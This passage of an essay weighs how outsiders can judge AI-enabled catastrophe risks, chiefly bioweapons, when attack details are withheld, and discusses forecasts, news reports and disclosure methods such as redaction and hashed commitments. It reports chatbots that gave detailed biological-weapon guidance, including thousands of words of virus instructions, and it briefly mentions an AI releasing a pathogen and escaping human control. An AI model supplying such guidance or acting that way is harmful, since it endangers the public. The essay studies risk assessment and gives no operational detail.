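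The conclusion that existing models posed no immediate risk depended on models that are now old, such as GPT-4. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) cites a later study in which ChatGPT did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists on hard questions about laboratory work. The objection to the threat models has held up better, because a high score on questions doesn't show how an attacker would complete the remaining steps.

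Several members of the team work for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, which could benefit if regulators worried less. But the team warns that treating its findings as a dismissal of the risk would be irresponsible. It reviewed only public evidence, so it could show that the public case was incomplete, but not whether governments or AI companies had a better one in private.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over roughly the next century. The philosopher David Thorstad criticises this estimate in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), where he says that he had a hard time getting effective altruists to tell him directly what the threat was supposed to be. He therefore collected experts' reasons for doubting it, then searched Ord's chapter for arguments strong enough to answer them.

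Thorstad found that Ord mostly cites facts sceptics already accept. Ord describes accidents in which pathogens escaped from laboratories, but Thorstad points out that nobody expects a repeat of the 1918 flu to end civilisation. Ord also describes the Soviet weapons programme, which had 9,000 scientists and tons of smallpox. Thorstad complains that Ord leaves out how far the programme fell short, since one expert believes it never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. When Ord asks what will happen once a group like Aum Shinrikyo can create a pandemic, Thorstad answers that Ord is asking a question rather than making an argument.

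A defender could say that Ord left out the dangerous details, and Thorstad's review can't rule this out. But Thorstad also finds little support for Ord's 1 in 10,000 estimate of the risk from natural pandemics, which involve no attack mechanism for an author to hide. Information hazards therefore probably don't explain at least some of the gaps Thorstad criticizes.

Thorstad argued that 10,000 repeats of Covid would not produce a single existential catastrophe. One reader replied, reasonably, that the right comparison is 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of them far deadlier. The same reader pointed out that amateur biology may be much more dangerous in 2085 than it is today, and that nobody could have direct evidence of this yet. The second point is a fair answer to a demand for proof, but it doesn't explain why the risk should be 1 in 30 rather than 1 in 3,000.

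### Arguments that don't need the details

Some defenders of these estimates argue that people can estimate the danger without knowing any particular mechanism. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) offers a version of this argument. He imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether there is a simple recipe with which a bright teenager could destroy the world, given $10,000 and a month. He calls these "recipes for ruin". Whether one exists depends on physics and current technology, and is a separate question from whether an AI could find it.

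Nielsen thinks it plausible that such recipes exist, because matter has surprised people so often. Fire would sound absurd to anyone who had never seen it, and it could be far more destructive if the air contained much more oxygen. About 2.4 billion years ago, some bacteria evolved a form of photosynthesis that released oxygen, which probably poisoned many other living things.

Nielsen also considers an argument against these recipes that uses the example of Ice-9, a form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. People sometimes say that if Ice-9 were possible, random molecular motion would have produced it in the oceans long ago. He replies that this makes Ice-9 unlikely to form by chance, but hardly shows that nobody could design it.

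For the world to be safe from recipes for ruin, he says, at least one of four things has to be true: they don't exist, AIs can't find them, safeguards stop people from getting them out of the AIs, or nobody is willing and able to use them. He doubts all four. With invented numbers, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a recipe exists, and a 50 per cent chance that each of the other three protections fails:

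10% × 50% × 50% × 50% = 1.25%

If the chance that a recipe exists is only 1 per cent, the result is about 0.1 per cent. Nielsen reports that people's intuitions about this vary enormously, with many unable to imagine such a recipe and others finding it easy. His argument is therefore a good reason not to dismiss the danger, but a poor basis for deciding whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in a thousand.

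A person who really knew a recipe would put the first number close to 100 per cent, and the total would rise to about 12.5 per cent. General arguments and secret knowledge can therefore lead to very different estimates, so an outsider needs to know which of them an expert is using. Outsiders can dispute the general argument, but it supports only the lower figure, so an expert who relies on a secret cannot use it to defend the higher one.

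### Is a convincing scenario dangerous in itself?

Nielsen goes further and argues that the vagueness of AI catastrophe scenarios is "something to celebrate and preserve". He heard an AI investor complain that the "doomers" never explain convincingly how things would go wrong, and he understood the frustration.

He reasons that the most direct way to prove a danger is to describe a concrete route to it. But a description becomes more like a set of instructions as it gets more complete and believable, so improving the argument makes the danger worse. Few people would be persuaded by the claim that an AI might discover a cheap way to make antimatter bombs. Giving instructions that anyone could check would persuade everybody, but it would also be disastrous.

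This works well for weapons that almost anyone could build, like the antimatter bomb in his example, but less well when an outline is enough to persuade experts or when few people could carry out the plan. The mirror life scientists, for instance, published a detailed case because an attacker could do little with it for years.

It also matters whether the people who could cause the harm want it to happen. Nielsen observes that a strong argument for a danger can lead people to avoid it. If someone in the early 1940s had shown convincingly that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build them. The argument, though frightening and detailed, would have been of little use to anyone who couldn't already make a bomb. In a case like that, publishing a convincing scenario would be much safer than withholding it.

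Nielsen adds that any route a person can describe in detail doesn't require superhuman intelligence. An expert's secret may be strong evidence of what a terrorist or a moderately capable AI could do, but it can't include plans that only a superintelligence would think of.

He uses the first argument to answer a common objection. For most dangers, the lack of a detailed scenario is a reason for doubt. Here, he says, authors have good reason not to write one, so its absence is only weak evidence against the danger. Bayes' rule supports him. Suppose the chance that somebody knows a sound route is 20 per cent, and nobody would publish a convincing account of an unsound one. Finding no convincing account in print would lower the estimate to about 2 per cent if people published sound routes 90 per cent of the time, but only to about 18 per cent if they withheld them 90 per cent of the time.

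In this example, silence never raises the estimate above 20 per cent, however cautious the authors are. Nielsen says that these difficulties exist whether the worries are well founded or "total baloney". His argument is a reason to give little weight to the absence of details, but it isn't evidence that a mechanism exists.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A 2022 forecasting tournament provides some evidence of what happens when people estimate a risk without discussing how it would come about. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting short-term events). Participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade each other.

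The organisers left some of the worst biological outcomes out of the main tournament, as explained by Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. They worried that written reasons and discussion might create information hazards. Instead, they asked about these outcomes in surveys before and after the tournament and did not collect reasons. These were the median forecasts at the end:

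| Outcome | Debated in the tournament? | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people | Yes | 4% | 10.25% |
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of people | Yes | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% | No | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% | No | 1% | 0.85% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | No | 0.01% | 1% |
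| Natural pathogen causes extinction | No | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

The experts and superforecasters differed most about extinction from an engineered pathogen, where the experts' forecast was a hundred times higher. The gap grew during the tournament as the superforecasters' estimate fell about tenfold and the experts' rose slightly.

Williams doesn't attribute the disagreement to the ban on discussion, and the other results don't fit that explanation very well. The groups nearly agreed on the risk of a natural pathogen killing a tenth of humanity, although they couldn't debate that either. Open debate didn't reliably bring people together, and *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence" over the tournament as a whole. Extinction is also an extreme outcome, so people have very little data to correct their guesses.

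Williams suggests two other explanations for the gap. The groups' estimates for particular routes were fairly close, but one or both groups may not have connected these with their overall estimates. For example, the median expert expected no biological attack to kill more than 100,000 people by 2050. The experts may also have been thinking of routes that the questions didn't cover, such as an AI deliberately releasing a pathogen. Written reasons would have helped show which explanation was right, but the organisers chose not to collect them.

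Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey. The organisers had recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk. When a reader asked about this, they said they expected their experts to be more worried than a typical sample, according to Williams. Some of the seven may also have learned about the danger from the same people.

Later work by the same institute suggests that new evidence may reduce disagreement more than debate does. The institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the results of a trial by the organisation Active Site, which tested whether chatbots helped novices with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' estimates of biological risk moved into a much narrower range after they saw the results and each other's forecasts. But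 some respondents may have moved towards the others only because they had seen their forecasts, which would make the agreement less impressive.

Outsiders also can't use either group's track record to decide whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those questions were short-term, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions.

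Some forecasts depend on conditions that outsiders can observe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of experts at solving virology problems. An OpenAI model did this within months of the survey. Outsiders can see that the condition has been met, but they can't check why the experts expected it to raise the risk fivefold.

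### Private fears and unpublished transcripts

Two news reports from 2026 gave readers part of the evidence. In one, Axios reported that AI leaders had privately said a killer pathogen worried them most, but it did not name them or say how many there were.

The question asked for the greatest worry, so the answers rank the risks but don't show their size. A person who thought every AI risk was tiny could still have answered it. Axios calls the pathogen plausible but not likely. The answers also may not be independent, because five leading executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, had signed an open letter about AI-derived biological weapons the month before.

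The leaders might well have given this answer even if none of them knew of a workable route, because the danger is widely discussed. Suppose a leader who knew of a workable route would name a pathogen 90 per cent of the time, and one who didn't would do so 80 per cent of the time. A reader who thought there was a 20 per cent chance that a leader knew of a route should then raise that estimate to only 22 per cent after hearing the leader name a pathogen. Readers therefore can't infer from the answer that the leaders have seen something secret.

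Axios also cites a survey in which 272 researchers gave a 12 per cent chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030. The survey counted more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage as a catastrophe. An expensive computer attack that killed nobody could qualify, so the 12 per cent covers more than deadly pandemics.

The New York Times revealed more, publishing short extracts from conversations in which chatbots discussed biological weapons. Scientists had given the newspaper transcripts of more than a dozen such conversations. It showed the transcripts to seven outside experts and included comments from some of them.

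The scientists withheld details for different reasons. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who had tested a chatbot for its maker, asked the newspaper not to name the pathogen the chatbot had discussed, in case naming it inspired an attack. He also wouldn't identify the chatbot, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement. That agreement protects the company, but it also prevents readers from finding out whether they use the product. Kevin Esvelt, who ran the mirror life test, shared some conversations but withheld others he thought were too dangerous.

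Readers can conclude from what was printed that chatbots have given detailed answers about such weapons and that some specialists took those answers seriously. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins called some of the suggested strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a biological weapons expert, thought the practical advice could help skilled biologists refine an attack.

Readers can't tell how much the chatbots would help an ordinary person. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert, compared making a virus to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together, and doubted that an amateur could do it. Readers also can't tell how typical the conversations were, because worried scientists chose which ones to share. An anonymous scientist got 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic. He said they contained errors but could still have helped significantly.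 Without the text, nobody else can judge whether the errors would have ruined the attempt.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all said that the conversations shared with the newspaper did not contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. That could be true even if Esvelt was right to worry about the conversations he withheld. Esvelt and Anthropic also disagreed about a toxin Claude had suggested for sterilising rodents. Esvelt thought a biologist could adapt it to people fairly easily, while Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said that plausible text is very different from what someone would need to act. Readers can't tell who is right because the newspaper sensibly didn't print the recipe.

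Having all the evidence doesn't always settle the matter either. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company stopped several scientists from using its models for research that could have helped make weapons. Anthropic could not tell whether they meant harm, because legitimate research can look the same.

### Why secrecy can push estimates either way

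If authors withhold the strongest routes to catastrophe they know of, people who judge the danger by what they can read will tend to give lower estimates. A similar effect can occur even when nothing is kept secret. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that many people find the idea of an AI escaping human control implausible and so wrongly dismiss the whole danger, including the danger from people who use AI as a tool. Readers who have seen only one kind of scenario have little reason to think about the others.

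Secrecy can also make estimates too high. Readers who are told that something is too dangerous to print may imagine the worst, and an imagined weapon has none of the practical problems of a real one. Silence is much weaker evidence of danger in a field where people have always been discouraged from talking than in one where specialists discussed a subject freely and then all stopped at once.

Another mistake is to count undisclosed information twice. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 3 per cent and mentions knowing things she can't publish. Her estimate presumably takes those things into account already, so an outsider who accepts it and then doubles it because of the secrets is making this mistake.

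These mistakes probably affect different people. Someone who already doubts the danger will notice how weak the published routes look, while someone who trusts the experts will take their silence as confirmation. Nielsen thinks many people choose a side on AI risk based on their friends and interests, because the available arguments aren't strong enough to change their minds. If so, withholding the details could push the two sides further apart.

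## Ways to check a withheld mechanism without publishing it

An author who withholds an attack route can still let other people check parts of the claim, either by showing the route to a few trusted people or by publishing information that isn't enough to carry out the attack. The public still has to trust somebody, though not always the author.

### Showing different people different amounts

Tiered disclosure gives audiences different levels of detail according to need and trust. Jackson and colleagues discussed it with 22 experts at a workshop on modelling AI risks. Participants supported sharing the general lessons of a risk model widely and reserving the detailed scenarios and numbers for trusted technical bodies. The information each body received could depend on its security clearance and legal mandate.

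Participants also suggested that the structure of a risk model may often be more useful to share than its parameter values. The structure is the set of steps and how they depend on each other, while the parameter values are numbers such as the chance that an attacker completes a step. These numbers may be more sensitive and may not apply in other settings.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company publishes a model with three steps in a row. It says that an attempt succeeds 6 per cent of the time but keeps the chance for each step private. A critic who thinks the first two steps each succeed at most half the time can work out how often the third would have to succeed, at the least, for the total to be right:

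6% ÷ (50% × 50%) = 24%

If the critic thinks 10 per cent is the most anyone could manage at the third step, the critic's total can't be more than 2.5 per cent. A company that claims a higher total must put at least one of the three steps above the critic's limit. It can say which step, and show that number to someone they both trust. The company also has to be careful about what it publishes, because anyone who has the total and all but one of the numbers can calculate the last.

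The structure isn't always safe to share. Jackson and colleagues include structural components among the things that might go only to trusted bodies. If an attack is a new combination of familiar steps, the list of steps is itself the sensitive information. Sharing the structure works best when people already know the outline of an attack and the sensitive part is how well each step works.

Anthropic has used a version of tiered disclosure for its AI model Claude Mythos Preview, which it decided was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing in April, with partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the company gave roughly 50 organisations access to the model so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers did.

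In May, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic would let partners share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public instead of keeping them inside the programme. A partner that has to keep its findings private can't tell outsiders whether the company's claims match what it saw.

Tiered disclosure can get information to people who could act on it and lets specialists check the details. Everyone else has to trust those specialists and whoever chose them. Tiered disclosure also carries legal risks. Workshop participants worried that someone who disclosed a danger before a defence was ready could face legal action or damage to their reputation. They suggested safe-harbour rules to protect people who disclose in good faith.

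### Publishing with the dangerous parts removed

An author can also publish the full argument with the dangerous parts blacked out. Unlike vague wording, this shows readers where something is missing and roughly how much.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 AI companies on 65 criteria, using only the policies in which the companies explain how they manage catastrophic risks. One criterion is whether a company uses risk models for every area of risk it has identified and publishes them "with potentially dangerous information redacted". For a full score, the company must also publish its method, the experts it involved and a list of the scenarios it identified, including those it decided not to prioritise.

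| Score for publishing risk models | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Meta, xAI |
| 25% | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia |
| 10% | G42, Amazon, Magic, Naver, Cohere |
| 0% | Microsoft |

On this scale, 50 per cent means decent information with important gaps, and 10 per cent means the company barely acknowledged the subject. xAI described in five steps how somebody might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, and Stelling and colleagues consider this description the leading practice in the industry. Meta matched the outcomes it wants to prevent with scenarios and with the abilities an AI would need. No company published probability or severity estimates for its risk models, so readers couldn't tell which scenarios a company considered most dangerous.

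A low score doesn't show that a company is hiding a risk model. The company may not have one, or may have published its reasoning elsewhere. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) has sections on its threat model and on specific pathways, but it isn't part of the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored. Stelling and colleagues work or have worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped G42 write its policy. Two of them also co-wrote the workshop paper, so the two publications don't independently support more disclosure.

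The case for openness is stronger in software security. Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025), in *Publish Your Threat Models!*, argue that software makers should publish their threat models, which describe what could go wrong with a product and what the maker has done about it. They say these documents "describe how you have secured your product, not how to break it". If publication seems dangerous, the product probably has a weakness that its maker should fix.

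They advise the maker to remove trade secrets and private details, then add enough context for an outsider to follow what remains. The maker can keep a defence secret but should still name the threat it addresses, because readers will otherwise think nobody noticed that threat. If the maker redacted every threat, its published threat model would contain only a claim that it had dealt with them all.

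Kohnfelder and Shostack give the example of the system that Apple and Google built to warn phone users who had been near someone with Covid. Many objections concerned designs that critics had imagined, or came from a fear that nobody had analysed the risks. Kohnfelder and Shostack think publishing the risks and defences made the debate better informed. People who have to imagine a catastrophe mechanism may also need a published account of the risks and defences.

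They also concede several dangers:

- A published threat model can reveal that the maker overlooked a real threat.
- It can show attackers where a defence is weak or missing.
- A disreputable competitor may copy it without doing the security work.
- Almost any information about a product helps attackers a little.

They argue that the benefits usually outweigh these dangers, but their paper is a position paper and doesn't test this.

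Their main reply to the first two dangers is to fix the weakness, which is hard when the weakness is in the human immune system. Unlike a software maker, which controls the product it describes, the author of a catastrophe scenario usually has no control over the defences. The advice on redaction still applies, so an author could write "two pages on how the AI gets into the laboratory, withheld because a person could use them today". Readers would know what was missing and why, but would have to trust that the two pages said what the author claimed.

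### Reviewers who publish their own verdict

A reviewer who has seen the withheld material can tell the public whether it supports the author's conclusion. This is more useful if the reviewer publishes the verdict independently, because an author summarising it can leave out the reviewer's doubts.

The UK AI Security Institute did something close to this after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, running its own tests of the model's hacking abilities and publishing the results. The institute found that the model was a step up from earlier leading models, as quoted in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It described how its tests had developed since 2023, from questions in a chat window to hacking challenges and multi-step simulated attacks. This gave readers who distrusted Anthropic's account of its own product a second account from a government body.

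But the institute was testing a model, not judging a secret attack route. Its results are evidence of what the model can do in a test, but they don't establish whether a particular catastrophe would follow. The New York Times came closer to reviewing withheld material when it showed chatbot transcripts to seven outside experts, though the newspaper chose which of their comments to print.

A reviewer of a withheld mechanism should say what they saw and what the author kept from them, so that readers can tell whether the reviewer read the whole argument or only a summary. Readers also need to know who chose the redactions, who paid for the review, and whether the author could change the verdict before publication. Hackenburg and colleagues gave this kind of account of their own persuasion data, explaining which transcripts they had withheld and why.

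AI companies promise little of this in their policies. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether independent experts review a company's risk models and are accountable for their opinions. Anthropic, G42 and xAI scored highest, at 50 per cent, and five companies scored zero. Anthropic's clearest promise covered audits of its security, not its main areas of risk. All 12 companies scored zero on whether they commit not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

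Workshop participants thought an organisation that sells services to an AI company shouldn't later audit that company. Jackson and colleagues suggest research into assigning evaluators at random, which would stop a company from choosing a friendly one. Participants also wanted an independent body that could receive sensitive reports, modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because companies were reluctant to share information directly with regulators.

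A reviewer's verdict is still one expert's opinion, so relying on it has the usual problems of deferring to experts. It is more useful if the reviewer gives reasons that are safe to publish. For example, a reviewer might write, "I doubt the third step, because it needs equipment that few laboratories have," which other specialists could dispute.

### Sealing a claim with a hash

A hash function is a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of letters and numbers. The same text always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string, or to find another text that gives the same string.

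An author can publish the hash of a secret document now and the document itself years later. Anyone can then hash the document and check that the result matches the published hash. This is a cryptographic commitment, and it works rather like leaving a letter in a sealed envelope in public view.

A hash alone does not protect a very short secret. If the document contained only the name of a pathogen, a reader could hash a few hundred names and see which one matched. The author can prevent this by adding a long string of random characters to the document before hashing it.

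Anthropic publishes hashes of software flaws that it hasn't yet disclosed. Its public ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026, each with the hash of a record describing one finding (Anthropic, 2026). According to *About this dashboard*, the sealed record includes the project's name, the flaw's location, a description and steps to reproduce it.

The ledger shows more about each flaw over time. Before Anthropic reports a flaw to the software's maintainers, readers see only the hash and a date. After the report, they can also see how serious the flaw is. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic reveals the project and the type of flaw, and readers can download the record and check it against the hash.

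Outsiders can use Anthropic's ledger to question whether the company is keeping to its own disclosure rules, even before the records are open and without knowing how the flaws work. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, a post on a security vendor's blog, Garrity pointed out that ten undisclosed findings were already past the company's stated 90-day limit and another 168 would soon reach it. The ledger also listed only 27 findings as fixed, although Anthropic had mentioned 88 published advisories.

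Anthropic says the commitment dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash or first listed it. To prove a date, a reader needs a copy of the hash that someone else saved or published at the time. On 23 May, Coopersmith (2026) copied the company's count of 1,596 disclosed flaws in 281 projects into a message to a public security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so Anthropic can't now change that figure unnoticed. A similar message containing the hashes would show that the sealed records existed by the day it was posted.

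A hash also can't show that a document is right. By November, outside security firms hired by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of its models' findings and confirmed 6,009, or about 94 per cent. Hashes of the 367 unconfirmed findings would look no different from hashes of the others. Anthropic considers the number of repairs a more reliable measure than the number of confirmed findings, and maintainers had repaired 629 flaws by then. Repairs can't be used to check a sealed plan for ending civilisation, because it has no maintainer who could examine it and release one.

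An author could cheat by sealing ten contradictory predictions and opening only the one that came true. Readers of a single sealed claim should therefore ask how many others the author has sealed. Anthropic's ledger makes such cheating harder because a withdrawn entry keeps its hash and date, with a note that the company withdrew it.

The forum commenter who wouldn't say which engineered bacteria would work could have written down the method and posted a hash of it. If someone else later published the same method, the commenter could have proved they knew it first. But the hash would not have helped titotal decide whether the bacteria would work.

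A hash is more useful with a reviewer, who can state publicly that they have read the document with that hash and say what they think of it. The author then can't revise the document after criticism and pretend that the new version is the original. This may be the only good use of a hash for a mechanism that nobody can safely publish.

### Describing the job instead of the method

An author can also say what a mechanism must achieve and which defences it must defeat, and leave out how it does so. For example, suppose someone claims to know how a thief could ruin an office party by stealing the cake, but doesn't want to give any colleagues ideas. The party starts at nine in the morning. Written by function, the scenario has three requirements:

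1. The thief gets a cake 60 centimetres wide out of a kitchen that opens only with a staff card.
2. The thief takes the whole cake past a guard at the building's only exit.
3. Nobody notices until half past eight, when it is too late to get another cake.

This doesn't tell anyone how to steal the cake, but colleagues can raise several objections:

- **The harm may not follow.** A bakery across the road opens at eight, so half an hour is enough to buy another cake. The theft would have to stay hidden for longer.
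- **The author has missed a defence.** Cleaners come into the kitchen at six and would notice that the cake had gone.
- **The requirements may conflict.** A thief could hide a slice under a coat, but not the whole cake.
- **One defence may work against every method.** The baker could deliver the cake at five to nine.

Colleagues can also question the author's estimate. If the author gives the theft a 30 per cent chance of success, but colleagues think the guard would stop nine out of ten people carrying something that large, the author has to explain why this thief would do better. Each answer reveals a little about the method, and after enough answers somebody will guess it, so it is sensible to decide beforehand which questions to answer.

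The colleagues can't find out whether any method meets all three requirements, so they still have to trust the author on that point, but no longer about the guard, the cleaners or the bakery. On the three-level scale, the scenario gives much more than a name but less than an outline of the attack, because it describes the obstacles and not the steps.

This approach makes it easy to set requirements that nothing could meet. Bakerlee and Alexanian's black-box virus, which kills 99 per cent of the people it infects and spreads like measles, is useful for discussing defences but isn't evidence that such a virus could exist. An author who wants the scenario to count as evidence should say whether anything known has met each requirement, and whether anything has met them all. Measles spreads very easily and rabies kills almost everyone who develops symptoms, but this doesn't show that one virus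 could do both.

People already write parts of scenarios this way, as the designers of Dark Winter did with the spread of smallpox. In one scenario in Meta's policy, an AI breaks into a company network that has every security update and extra login checks. It does this without human help, either quickly or for much less than criminals would charge. Meta names no particular flaw but lists the general stages of the attack, so a network engineer can still ask what other defences such a company would have.

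### Biology, computer attacks and manipulation

These methods work differently in the three areas, mainly because people can test some attacks more safely than others.

| Method | Biology | Computer attacks | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered disclosure | Even the list of steps may have to stay with a few people | Trusted partners can repair what they learn about | It is harder to decide who the defenders are |
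| Redaction | The gap may be permanent | The gap can close after a repair | Authors can publish the method and keep some transcripts private |
| Reviewer with access | Can judge the argument but usually can't test it | Can often reproduce the attack | Can read transcripts and run a study with volunteers |
| Hash | Nobody may ever be able to publish the document | The author can open it after a repair | Proves what someone said, but not why it worked |
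| Writing by function | Speed of spread, deaths, time before detection | The systems and defences the attack must get past | Who must do what, how soon, and against whose advice |

Computer attacks are the easiest to check. Reviewers can often reproduce a flaw, and the software's maintainers can confirm it by repairing it. Authors can also often refer to a step by citing MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, without revealing anything new. Jackson and colleagues say that no equivalent catalogue exists for biological and similar weapons, manipulation, or loss of control over AI. Authors in those areas have to describe the steps themselves, and they may differ on when naming a step becomes outlining it.

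In biology, the best way to check a specific route is probably to have a reviewer read the withheld details, since nobody can safely try it. Describing a pathogen by what it does is better for planning defences, because officials can use the numbers without knowing where the pathogen came from. Neither method can replace an experiment, so reasonable reviewers may still disagree.

Redaction and review can be more informative for manipulation than in biology, as the partial release by Hackenburg and colleagues showed. In the AI-box experiment, the players could have agreed to let a psychologist read the secret transcripts and publish an opinion on whether the gatekeeper seemed to be trying to resist and whether the argument might work on other people. The psychologist could have done this without repeating the argument.

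An independent author can immediately describe a withheld mechanism by its function, at no cost and without anyone's permission. The author can also mark each gap, explain why it is there, and post a hash of the full version somewhere that other people archive.

The other methods are harder for an author working alone. Tiered disclosure requires trusted recipients, and an official or a company may not answer a stranger's email. The author may also have no legal protection if the recipient objects. Finding a reviewer is easier than setting up tiers, but it still requires a specialist willing to read something dangerous and sign an opinion on it. Even a short statement would help, such as "I read the document with this hash, and I think the method meets the second requirement but not the third".

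Posting a hash also has risks. It reveals that a secret exists, which creates an attention hazard, and the full document can leak. An author who has only a rough idea for an attack shouldn't work out the details just to have something to hash.
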